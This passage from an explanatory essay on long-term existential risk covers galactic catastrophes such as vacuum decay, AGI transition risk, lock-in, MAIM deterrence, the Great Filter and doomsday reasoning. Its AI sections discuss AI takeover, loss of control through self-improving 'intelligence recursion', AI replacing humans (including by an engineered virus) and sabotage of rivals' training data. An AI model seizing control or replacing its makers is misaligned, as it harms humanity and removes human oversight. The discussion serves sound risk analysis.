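| Strange matter that converts ordinary matter | 20% | 80% | Yes |
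| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | Yes |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% | Yes |
| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% | Yes |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | Yes |

The self-replicating machines would be spacecraft that attack every inhabited system and build copies of themselves from whatever they find. The 10% figures for speculative physics mostly reflect ignorance, and Stone says a conservative figure would be nearer 1%. If the ten dangers were independent, the table would give a 99.6% chance that at least one is real and could end a galactic civilisation. Stone also guesses that the list contains fewer than half of the dangers that exist.

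The rest of the argument depends on the number of inhabited systems. A galaxy may contain hundreds of millions of them, too far apart for any government to supervise because messages between them take years. The inhabitants of any system might cause a disaster by accident or on purpose. Stone thinks the most likely motive for a deliberate one is a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale. Because one such disaster is enough, even a tiny chance per system makes the overall chance close to certain.

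In the birth-death model, c now grows with the number of settlements instead of staying fixed. Suppose ten settlements grow at the earlier rates, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per century of destroying all the others. After about 16,000 years there would be roughly 100 million settlements, and on average one such disaster would already have happened. Growth would protect the civilisation from local disasters, but it would also lead to the civilisation's destruction.

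As with nuclear war, a tiny chance becomes a near certainty only over a long enough period, and only if it doesn't fall too fast. If 100 billion systems lasted a billion years, a 50% chance of survival would require a risk of about one in 1.4 billion billion per system per century. This requirement is extreme, but it allows some risk, and a danger that physics rules out would meet it.

### How many settlements are safest

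Ord accepted the essay's central point in a comment. He had long thought that extra settlements do not protect against risks that strike them all, but had not noticed that they also create more opportunities for such risks. He offered a model in which each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can restore whatever is lost unless all the planets are destroyed in the same century. With n planets, the risk to the whole civilisation per century is roughly 0.1ⁿ + n/1,000,000.

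| Settled planets | Risk per century | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | practically nil |
| 2 | 1% | practically nil |
| 6 | 0.0007% | 93% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 1 million | 63% | practically nil |

Ord stressed that he chose the inputs arbitrarily, so the figure of six is not a recommendation. The pattern depends less on those inputs, because the first few backups remove nearly all local risk, while the number of parties that could cause a wider catastrophe keeps growing.

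He doubted that a large population within one star system has the same effect, because a well-governed system can restrain its most reckless citizen, but there may be nobody who can restrain the most reckless system. He also suggested settlements that would add little danger. Some might hold only machines that gather energy. In others, people might live with simple technology, or inside virtual worlds from which they could not affect anything outside.

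### Whether the dangers are independent

One commenter objected that Stone's calculation treats uncertainty about the world as if it were an independent risk for each settlement. This matters most for speculative physics, such as vacuum decay. If vacuum decay is physically impossible, a trillion settlements could try to cause it for a billion years without success. More settlements make this catastrophe more likely only if it is possible, so someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that it can be triggered should give it a probability of at most 25%, however many settlements there are.

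Other commenters questioned whether self-replicating machines could overwhelm an advanced civilisation that was watching for them. One argued that defenders have the advantage in space, because a distant attacker must focus a lot of energy on a small target, which can dodge by moving unpredictably. Stone had assumed that attack always wins at the limits of technology. No one has fought such a war, but the argument about aiming rests on ordinary physics, whereas Stone's main example of an unstoppable attack was vacuum decay, which is hypothetical.

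### Vacuum decay

Physicists use "vacuum" for the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space. Our vacuum may be only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway up a hill. If the fields in some small region were pushed into a lower-energy state, a bubble of the new vacuum would expand at almost the speed of light and change the laws of physics inside it. Nothing inside the bubble could survive, and there would be almost no warning before it arrived.

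Stone also led the first structured survey of physicists on the subject, reported in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025). Of the 105 specialists contacted, 20 replied. On average, they gave a 45.6% probability that our vacuum is metastable and, if it is, an 18.8% probability that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. Multiplying the two averages gives about 9%.

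The answers behind these averages were sharply split. On the second question, 11 of the 20 answered zero and five answered 90% or more. Several who answered zero reasoned that the hot early universe, or some natural event since, would already have caused the decay if anything could. Those who answered 90% or more reasoned that a sufficiently determined civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. Stone and colleagues do not present the sample as representative, and they say the results have no bearing on the safety of existing or planned physics experiments.

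The 50% in Stone's table is the probability that vacuum decay is possible at all. A commenter pointed out that the surveyed experts thought it much less likely that anyone could cause it. Stone answered that the most persuasive respondent gave a probability of 100%.

*Destroying the universe* estimates a probability of about 25% that someone could trigger vacuum decay. Based on present measurements, it gives a 70% probability that the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, makes our vacuum metastable. Triggering the decay would take less than a kilojoule, but it would require arranging a great many Higgs particles in one exact pattern within a minute region, and no known method comes close. Tiny black holes might also trigger it, if they can cause decay at all, but an accelerator built with existing methods to make them would be almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way. The essay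 assigns a probability of about 10% to these two routes together and 16% to unknown effects of quantum gravity.

Throughout the Earth's history, cosmic rays have produced collisions about 50 times as energetic as those in the Large Hadron Collider, so the next few generations of colliders pose no danger. This does not show that it would be safe for a civilisation to collide many particles at once in a planned arrangement, if it could do so.

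The same essay models settlers spreading across the universe, some of whom trigger vacuum decay. If the settlers expand fast enough, those at the frontier stay ahead of the decay bubbles forever, because the expansion of the universe limits how far any bubble can reach. If the bubbles catch up with the frontier, almost nothing survives. Even vacuum decay is not a perfect common-cause risk, though escaping it would require travel at very nearly the speed of light.

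### Governing the galaxy

Stone's first essay proposed banning interstellar travel until people had worked out how to govern a galaxy. The government would have to know every route to disaster, observe anyone who might be taking one and be impossible to overthrow. Stone compared creating such a government to creating God. There may be time to work this out, since the median forecast Stone cites for the first interstellar mission is 2248.

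In the sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), Stone is less sure of the threat, and puts the probability that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation anywhere between 20% and 70% "depending on the day". Reversing an earlier view, Stone also now expects fundamental physics to favour the defender in a war in space.

The sequel argues that disaster is inevitable only if the actors in space are powerful, numerous and free to diverge from one another, so removing any one of these features would make it avoidable. Limiting the energy each civilisation may control could prevent the most demanding experiments, but somebody stronger would have to enforce the limit. People could live in virtual worlds, or send only machines to other stars. Or every settlement could start with the same AI systems and receive the same updates, so that they all behaved predictably.

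Each remedy weakens the protection that settlements give one another in the birth-death model, which depends on their failing separately. Common rules and common software make settlements more likely to fail together. Stone acknowledges that a central authority would be a single point of failure, and that an enforcer could become corrupt or cause the catastrophe itself. The risk from the controlling system would then have to be negligible, as with Bostrom's surveillance system.

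Stone doesn't choose between the plans, and thinks the danger would largely disappear if advanced civilisations tended to reach the same moral conclusions. They would only need to agree that nobody should run an experiment that might destroy everyone else.

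## Artificial general intelligence

Stone's plan to run every settlement on the same AI systems requires AI that stays predictable for millions of years. Nobody knows how to build such systems, and people may have to deal with powerful AI long before they reach another star. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that combines three abilities at or above the top human level: acting independently, working across many domains, and performing mental tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks.

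AGI would be a second general intelligence on Earth. It could destroy humanity, but some people see it as a way to bring every other existential risk close to zero.

### A dangerous step

Suppose that building AGI carries a one-off 10% risk of existential catastrophe and leaves a total risk of one in ten million per century afterwards, while a civilisation that never builds AGI faces a steady risk of 0.1% per century. The table compares these two cases, using invented figures, and adds two more in which AGI lowers the later risk less.

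| Path | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI, steady 0.1% per century | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 10% once, then one in ten million per century | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% once, then 0.05% per century | 90% | 86% | 55% | 0.6% |
| 10% once, then 0.1% per century | 89% | 81% | 33% | 0.004% |

The civilisation without AGI has the better chance of survival for about the first 10,500 years. Over a million years, it has almost no chance, while the civilisation that took the 10% risk from AGI and then became very safe has a 90% chance.

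This result rests on an unexplained assumption that the risk drops after the transition. Surviving the arrival of AGI would not by itself make nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens less dangerous, and AGI could help people invent new weapons. In the last row, a civilisation takes the 10% risk and is no safer afterwards.

The comparison also assumes that people can't become safe without AGI. If they had a 50% chance of reaching the same very low risk without it, building AGI would improve their odds of surviving a million years only if a successful transition had more than about a 56% chance of reducing risk to that level.

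Even someone who wants AGI for the sake of the distant future has little reason to hurry. At a background risk of 0.1% per century, waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival by about 0.01 percentage points. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of the transition from 10% to 9.99%. Waiting could still do harm if careful developers waited while reckless ones caught up.

The transition may be hard to control once it starts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. In its example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. Developers could not rehearse the later stages without risking the disaster they wanted to avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues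 think that running the recursion at full speed would probably end in a loss of control.

Some fear that governments racing to build artificial general intelligence might accept an existential risk of 10% or more rather than fall behind a rival. They report that the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A 10% risk is over 30,000 times that limit.

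AGI may not be a single step, however. If each new generation of AI carries a 0.5% risk, the total risk over twenty generations is about 10%. People could also lose control gradually. Companies and armies might hand one decision after another to AI because rivals that did so were faster, until society could no longer function without it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that delegation to AI becomes an existential catastrophe only when people have lost influence over the future with no realistic way to regain it. Until then, they may still be able to overrule or replace the systems. The risk of such a loss is closer to a state risk, since it can add up for as long as people depend on AI they cannot fully oversee.

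### Whether people can slow the transition

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep to a voluntary halt. Armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

Aguirre thinks governments can prevent AGI if they choose to. Only a few companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, so regulators could measure the computation that developers use to train and run AI systems, cap both amounts, and have manufacturers build the limits into the chips. He would also make developers of highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems strictly liable for any harm. He thinks the main thing missing is political and social will. He doesn't rule out building such systems eventually, once people understand them well enough to do it safely.

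The two sides are closer on enforcement than they seem. Hendrycks and colleagues say a treaty without verification would be ineffective, but they also propose chips that report their location, cameras that reveal tampering, and satellite searches for undeclared data centres. They intend these measures mainly to keep chips from terrorists and smugglers, but they could also help states verify compliance with a treaty.

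Chip controls work only while dangerous AI needs many chips. If better methods let a small group train AGI on ordinary computers, inspectors would have far more places to watch. Even if a ban held forever, humanity would still need another way to lower the remaining risk, as the first row of the table shows.

### AGI as a way to make survival last

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raised the possibility that AI could put civilisation under the control of a single agency able to manage existential risks. Such an agency could provide the policing and global governance he later considered as remedies for dangerous inventions. Thorstad set this argument aside in *High risk, low reward* because it depends on questions about AI that he could not settle in one paper.

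To keep the risk negligible for a million years, an agency would have to keep working for all that time, not just for a century. No human institution has come close to lasting a million years, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only twelve years.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions have usually failed because outsiders conquered them, their leaders died, new technology changed people's values, or their own members rebelled. AGI could prevent several of these failures. AI systems need not age or die, and a state run by loyal AI systems would not depend on soldiers who might change sides. If that state governed the whole world, no foreign power could invade it.

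The institution would first have to preserve its goals. A written constitution leaves room for dispute about what its authors meant, but the institution could store an entire AI mind that understood its purpose and consult fresh copies of that mind whenever a new question arose.

Copying can make storage extremely reliable. Suppose an institution keeps several copies of a record, and each has an independent 1% chance of damage every year. At the end of each year, the institution restores every copy to the version that most of them share. With three copies, the chance that most are damaged in the same year is about 0.03%. With five, it is about 0.001%. With 21, the chance of this happening even once in a million years is about one in 30 billion. The number of copies needed grows only slowly with the length of time, so physical decay need not limit how long the goals last.

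As with settlements in space, extra copies give no protection against an event that destroys them all. Finnveden and colleagues think an AI civilisation could make such events very rare. It could spread its copies across the Earth and later into space. Human diseases could not infect it, and it could run on nuclear power or stored energy through the dark years after a huge volcanic eruption.

An AI system whose goals are stored perfectly might still stop acting on them, because it has to learn about a changing world, and what it learns might alter its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could often reset its systems to an earlier, well-tested state. Copies that had not seen the new information could supervise those that had, and many copies could consider an important decision separately and vote on it. A very cautious institution could forbid new philosophy or technology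 that might cause a change of mind.

All this assumes that people can build AI that reliably shares the institution's goals. Finnveden and colleagues think this is probably achievable, given enough time and effort. The AI would only need to be human-level, and an institution that already dominated the world could use slow, expensive methods because it could ban faster, less reliable rivals. Before anyone reached that position, competition might leave no time for such care. If people deployed AGI widely without solving this problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect that AI systems with other goals would probably end up in control.

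They are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, where an institution could simply stop all change. They also think it is more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, unless it met a powerful alien civilisation. These are judgements about what is feasible, not predictions that anyone will build such an institution.

Whether lock-in could last that long has been contested in arguments about AI. *Weak point in “most important century”* lists its author's earlier claim that AI could make societies stable for billions of years among the weakest in the argument, and calls the original discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* explains the mechanism much more fully, but it doesn't claim to have excluded every source of drift, and no one has tested an AI institution for even a century.

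The institution also wouldn't have to be perfectly stable from the start. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that its founders might first make it stable for a few decades, use that time to make it stable for a few centuries, and so on. If its chance of failing was 1% in the first century and halved every century after that, it would have about a 98% chance of lasting indefinitely. Indefinite survival requires this kind of decline in risk, and stabilizing the institution in stages is a proposed way to achieve it.

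### When the thing that lasts is the catastrophe

The same methods would preserve bad goals equally well. In an interview quoted in *What is lock in*, Finnveden calls a property of the world locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. This definition covers both a lasting democracy and a lasting tyranny, and the tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe.

Suppose that each century brings a 1% chance of extinction, a 1% chance of locking in a good future and a 1% chance of locking in a disastrous one, until one of these happens. Each outcome then has a one-in-three chance. If people made both kinds of lock-in ten times as likely per century, the chance of extinction would fall from 33% to about 5%, but the chance of a disastrous lock-in would rise from 33% to 48%. The total chance of existential catastrophe (extinction or a disastrous lock-in) would fall only from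 67% to 52%.

People would do better to make the good outcome more likely before locking anything in. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except changes its founders endorsed, such as those made through democratic votes or moral reflection. It might permanently ban weapons of mass destruction and leave most other questions open. Some stability may be necessary to stop a later group from locking in something worse.

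A lock-in can also do harm without being bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) imagines a strong world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasted. The paper separates the effect on survival from the effect on the quality of the future:

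change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

P₀ and P₁ are the chances of avoiding existential catastrophe without and with the government, and K₀ and K₁ are the corresponding values of the future if people avoid it. If K₀ is 100, the government adds 1 by making survival more likely and subtracts 5 by making the future worse, for a net loss of 4. Someone who considered only existential risk would still recommend the government.

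This example depends on the risk lasting only one century. If the 1% risk returned every century and the government removed it each time, the government would be the better choice over ten centuries or more, assuming that every century without the government was worth the same. The argument against accepting a permanent loss in exchange for safety is therefore strongest when the danger will soon pass by itself.

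### Living alongside AI systems

The discussion of lock-in assumed that one institution would control nearly all powerful AI. If AI systems instead became a lasting population with goals of their own, humans and AI might still reach an equilibrium.

One argument for this starts from how species with different goals already live together. Some help each other. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, and gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents near their young. Others avoid conflict, as swimmers do when they keep away from jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them. Most species ignore each other, just as people rarely think about plankton.

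On this view, AI systems with goals unlike ours would probably also cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us. Greater ability would make it easier for them to kill us, but also to trade with us or get what they needed elsewhere. Fighting us would harm them too, since even a weak group can do a lot of damage when desperate. Greater ability alone is therefore no reason to expect extermination rather than coexistence.

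Examples of species that ignore each other may make coexistence with AI look more likely than it is. Most of these species don't compete for the same resources, so they are weak evidence about a conflict over land or energy. People have driven many rainforest species to extinction without meaning to harm them, by clearing their habitat. An AI civilisation that wanted much of the Earth's surface for power stations and data centres could do the same to us.

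Cooperation also lasts only as long as the need for it. People bred and fed working horses for thousands of years, but kept far fewer once engines could do the work more cheaply. AI systems might likewise need human workers at first and then build machines to replace them. Greater AI ability could therefore make humans easier to do without as well as easier to trade with. Aguirre expects superhuman AI to become "not just a second species but a replacement species".

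A dynamic equilibrium between humans and AI would need some process that restored it after a disturbance. Two roughly equal populations might deter each other from cheating, but if AI systems kept improving while people stayed much the same, a given dispute would become less and less dangerous for the AI systems. Laws or agreements among the AI systems could still protect people, but only as long as the AI systems were willing to enforce them, since people would have little power to do so.

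Coexistence would also be a state risk, because even a small chance of a fatal breakdown in each century would add up. Examples of species that have coexisted for thousands of years cannot show that the risk is low enough for coexistence to last a million years.

### Deterrence between states that build AI

Before any such coexistence begins, the states building advanced AI have to deal with one another. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to sabotage the project, because the state could either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else.

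The rivals might begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could launch open cyberattacks on its power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

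They suggest that states could keep the standoff from turning into a war by agreeing in advance on what each kind of attack means, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. AI inspectors might eventually check a site and report only whether it was following the rules, which would protect its other secrets.

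*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising but limited. Sabotage would probably slow AI development rather than stop it for good, and it could lead to military escalation. A state might also attack a data centre in the mistaken belief that a rival was training its most advanced system there. Rivals would have good reason to hide their projects, which would make such mistakes more likely.

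These limits make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence in one important way. A government can usually tell whether someone has used a nuclear weapon, but it may be unable to tell how close a training run is to producing superintelligence. Each side would have to act on uncertain information before a rival succeeded. Acting too early might start a war, and waiting too long might be fatal.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades. If it had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 67% chance of lasting twenty years but only a 13% chance of lasting a century, and it would eventually fail if governments relied on it permanently. Twenty years could still be very useful if researchers spent them learning to control AI and governments spent them building a verification system.

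### Whose survival counts

The chance of surviving the transition to AGI also depends on who has to survive it. Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth. AI systems built here would fit that description, so their replacing all humans might not be an existential catastrophe. His 2013 version, which Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*, also covers the drastic destruction of this life's "potential for desirable future development". Whether the replacement was a catastrophe would then depend on whether the AI systems went on to create a desirable future.

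*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that someone who wanted only to maximise the survival of civilisation that began with humans would have no reason to prioritise keeping AI aligned with human goals, because an AI takeover could kill every human and still leave a civilisation running. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which a superintelligent AI creates a nearly worthless future but preserves *Homo sapiens*, much as people conserve giant pandas. This would still be an existential catastrophe, even though humans survived.

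Aguirre is concerned with human control. He argues that even if a superintelligence treated people well, the future would belong to it and the human era would be over. Someone who uses Bostrom's definition could accept that description and still think the outcome was good.

The disagreement can change the risk of the transition a great deal. The next table gives an invented probability to each of four outcomes.

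| Outcome | Probability | Intelligent life from Earth survives | Humans survive | Humans keep control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces humans and creates a flourishing civilisation | 5% | Yes | No | No |
| AI replaces humans and creates nothing of value | 5% | Yes | No | No |
| AI rules for ever but keeps humans alive | 10% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Humans keep control of AI and use it well | 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

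The risk is zero if it is enough for some intelligent life from Earth to survive, 10% if humans must survive, and 20% if they must also stay in control. Under Bostrom's definition, it is between 5% and 15%, depending on how desirable a future would be in which humans survive but AI is in control. Two people could therefore agree on how likely each outcome is and still disagree about whether the risk is negligible.

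Counting AI systems as our successors might make the transition to artificial general intelligence look safer, but they would still have to survive everything that came after it. They might not need crops or catch diseases, but they could fight one another or make a fatal mistake with a new technology, so they too would need a negligible level of risk to last.

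## Intelligent life elsewhere and after us

Like AI systems, other intelligent life might outlast humanity. It may already exist on other planets, and another intelligent species could evolve on Earth after we are gone. How long other civilisations last would be evidence about our own chances of survival, and one of them might destroy us. If others were left to carry on, our extinction might be a smaller loss.

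### The lifetime term in the Drake equation

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down a formula for the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

R* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the share of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The term f_l is the share of habitable planets on which life begins, f_i is the share of planets with life on which it becomes intelligent, and f_c is the share of intelligent civilisations that we could detect. Multiplying these six terms gives the number of detectable civilisations that appear each year. L is the average number of years they last.

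Because L is an average, a few very long-lived civilisations can account for almost all of it. If 99% of civilisations last 1,000 years and 1% last a billion, the average is about ten million years. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) uses an optimistic rate of one new civilisation per century, which gives N = 0.01 × L. At that rate, the galaxy would contain about 100,000 civilisations at any time, and only about ten of them would be short-lived.

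If astronomers detected another civilisation, it would therefore very probably have already survived for a long time. The detection would show that long survival is possible, but a young civilisation like ours might still have only a 1% chance of it. Even finding many civilisations could not show that any can survive for ever. As Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) point out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, lifetimes beyond about ten billion years make no difference to N, because the galaxy has not existed for long enough.

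### The Great Filter

Astronomers have so far found no intelligent life beyond Earth. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 where everybody was. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) explain that even slow ships could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, roughly a hundredth of its age. A spacefaring species that arose before us has therefore had plenty of time to get here.

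The economist Robin Hanson argued that some barrier, which he called the Great Filter, must stop nearly all dead matter from turning into a civilisation that spreads across its galaxy. He listed nine steps in that process. Life on Earth has taken the first eight, and the ninth is the spread across the galaxy. If nobody has completed all nine, at least one of them must be extremely unlikely.

Our prospects depend on whether the filter is behind us or ahead of us. It is behind us if life hardly ever begins, in which case our future may be open. But if life and intelligence are common, something ahead of us stops almost every civilisation, perhaps by destroying it. Evidence that life had begun independently on Mars would be bad news, because it would suggest that life begins easily. According to Centauri Dreams (2013), Bostrom hoped that the Curiosity rover would find no signs of life there.

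Suppose we think it equally likely that life almost never begins, that intelligence almost never evolves, and that civilisations almost never survive. Suppose also that our own chance of long survival is 50% if the filter is behind us and practically nil if it is ahead. Our overall chance is then 33%. Independent life on Mars would rule out the first possibility, that life almost never begins, and our chance would drop to 25%. Fossils of complex Martian animals would be worse, because they would also rule out some of the possible obstacles between simple life and intelligence. These conclusions would hold only if the Martian life were unrelated to ours. Impacts can throw rocks from one planet to the other, and microbes carried inside them would not be evidence of how easily life begins.

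A filter ahead of us need not be an existential risk. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that civilisations may be unable to keep growing exponentially, in which case they could survive without filling the galaxy. Mills and colleagues mention the science fiction idea that an older species stops anyone else from spreading. They also say that most people who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky.

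The filter also doesn't have to be a single thing. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) proposes that advanced life is rare simply because of "the statistics of survival in a generally dangerous universe". At a steady risk of 1% per century, only about one civilisation in 23,000 would last 100,000 years. But if a new one had appeared every century for ten billion years, over 4,000 would have reached that age, and any of them might have begun to spread. So ordinary dangers could kill off nearly every civilisation without leaving the galaxy empty. Sandberg and colleagues similarly argue that any proposed filter would do little to explain the silence if it destroyed only 99% of civilisations.

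### Why an empty sky may be unsurprising

Sandberg and colleagues think the silence needs no special explanation. In their view, it seems puzzling because people put a single best guess into each term of the Drake equation, as if they knew its value. They illustrate this by multiplying nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we set every factor to its average of 0.1, the chance of intelligent life per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of its having none is about 4 in 10^44. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few very low values make the product tiny.

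They then gave each real term a range that reflects how little scientists know about it. The widest range by far, 200 orders of magnitude or more, is for the origin of life. Their calculation gives an average of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, but also a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Taking the silence into account raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy to between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe to between 39% and 85%. The failure to pick up radio signals hardly changes either chance, while the absence of any alien settlement in our part of the galaxy has the largest effect.

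The silence lowers their median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of at least seven, and in one version by about 10^37, but it lowers their median estimate of L by at most a factor of about two. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

Anyone who treats the lack of evidence for alien civilizations as a strong warning about our future must believe they know roughly how hard it is for life and intelligence to appear. Sandberg and colleagues accept that their conclusion could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about these past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. Discovering life that arose independently on Mars would remove much of that uncertainty, so even on their view it could make the lack of evidence a bad sign.

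### Whether AI is the filter

Garrett proposes that AI destroys nearly all civilisations before they settle other planets. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within decades, whereas a self-sufficient settlement on another planet may take many decades or centuries, and he expects other civilisations to develop the two in the same order. He therefore estimates that a technological civilisation typically lasts 100 to 200 years (L in the Drake equation). If one new civilisation arose per century, the galaxy would contain only one or two at a time, which is consistent with our not having detected any others.

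The obvious objection is that AI systems might survive their makers. Garrett suggests that a superintelligence could wipe out the species that built it by releasing an engineered virus. But astronomers could still find the AI, and Garrett himself says that an AI civilisation would be especially well suited to exploring space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) develops this objection, arguing that it is hard to explain why a civilisation with AI and industry that runs without people would never send out at least a few quiet probes.

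AI explains the silence better if it usually destroys itself along with its makers. This might happen in a nuclear war started by AI-controlled weapons, which Garrett also considers. Such disasters would have to happen to almost every civilisation. If just one civilisation in ten million, or the AI systems it built, lasted a billion years, it would add 100 years to L, as much as Garrett's lower estimate for the whole term.

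The silence is also poor evidence that AI is so dangerous, because if life is rare, that would explain it equally well. If other civilisations have been common, the silence counts against the idea that AI systems usually replace their makers and then spread through space.

### Doomsday reasoning

In *Universal Doomsday*, Austin Gerig, Ken Olum and Alexander Vilenkin try to estimate our chance of survival without astronomical observations. They start with the chance described earlier, one half to the power N for N independent threats, and adjust it because we live early in our civilisation's history, before it has spread to other planets.

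The adjustment comes from an older idea called the doomsday argument. Suppose a short-lived civilisation contains about as many people as have lived so far, and a long-lived one contains a billion times as many. If you think of yourself as a random member of the human race, being born this early would be very surprising in a long-lived civilisation but not at all surprising in a short-lived one. Bayes' rule then reduces an even chance of long survival to about one in a billion.

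Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin show that the argument is weaker if the universe contains many civilisations. A random person is then a billion times as likely to belong to a given long-lived civilisation as to a given short-lived one, which cancels the low chance of being born early in it. Our chance of long survival is simply the fraction f of civilisations that survive. But nobody knows f, and our early birth is evidence that it is low. The share of all people who are born early is

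1 / (1 + f(R − 1)),

where R is the ratio of the two sizes, here a billion. If half of all civilisations survive, about one person in 500 million is born early. If only one civilisation in a million survives, about one person in 1,000 is. Our early birth therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the gloomier universe by about 500,000.

The table applies their formulas with R at a billion.

| Independent threats | Chance of long survival before adjustment | After, with many civilisations | After, with only ours |
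|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.8% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 2 | 25% | 0.5% | 1 in 3 billion |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.07% | 1 in 7 billion |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.003% | 1 in 31 billion |

The result depends heavily on guesses about unknown threats. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin also consider a case where each threat destroys half of all civilisations but nobody knows how many threats there are. The adjusted chance of survival is about 2% if large numbers of threats are extremely unlikely, but about four in a million if they are only fairly unlikely. Before the adjustment, the two guesses give almost the same chance, about 40% by the paper's formulas (its text gives about 80%).

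Many people reject this way of reasoning. Nobody picked us at random from a list of everyone who will ever live, and it is unclear why we should reason as if somebody had. Others accept the random draw but add the self-indication assumption, which holds that your existence is evidence for possibilities that contain more people. If two universes have the same number of civilisations, one where half of them survive contains about 500,000 times as many people as one where a millionth do. Giving the first universe 500,000 times as much weight exactly cancels the adjustment.

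Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin disagree with each other about the self-indication assumption, which has strange consequences. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) note in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* that it would make us almost certain that the universe is enormous or infinite, even without astronomical evidence.

Whoever is right about the probabilities, the adjustment is of little use for deciding how to survive, because it contains no information about any actual danger. A civilisation that had dismantled its weapons would get the same answer as one that was about to use them, if both started from the same prior.

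### Civilisations that expand

Other civilisations could also be a danger to us. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which expand in every direction at a steady speed, visibly change the space they control, and prevent others like us from arising there.

Hanson and colleagues wanted to explain why humanity appeared so early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times as long. If intelligence takes several very unlikely steps to evolve, most of it should appear in the distant future, on planets that have had far more time. But if grabby civilisations eventually filled the universe, any civilisation that appeared in empty space, as ours did, would have to appear before then.

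The model has only three parameters. The first is how steeply the chance of a new grabby civilisation rises with time, which Hanson and colleagues estimate from the number of unlikely steps in the history of life on Earth. The second is the overall rate at which such civilisations appear, which they estimate by assuming that our own date is a typical one for a grabby civilisation to begin. The third is the speed of expansion, which they infer is more than half the speed of light because we see none of the huge regions that slower civilisations would control. At such speeds, most grabby civilisations close enough for us to see would already have reached us.

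On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, though only about one galaxy in a million gives rise to one. If our descendants also expand, they will meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If they don't expand, the other civilisation will have to cover the whole distance, which will take about twice as long (ignoring the expansion of the universe).

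In one scenario, with expansion at half the speed of light, the chance of a meeting within 19 million years is 1%, or about one in 19 million per century. That chance is negligible for a civilisation that hopes to last a million years, but a meeting is likely for one that hopes to last several billion.

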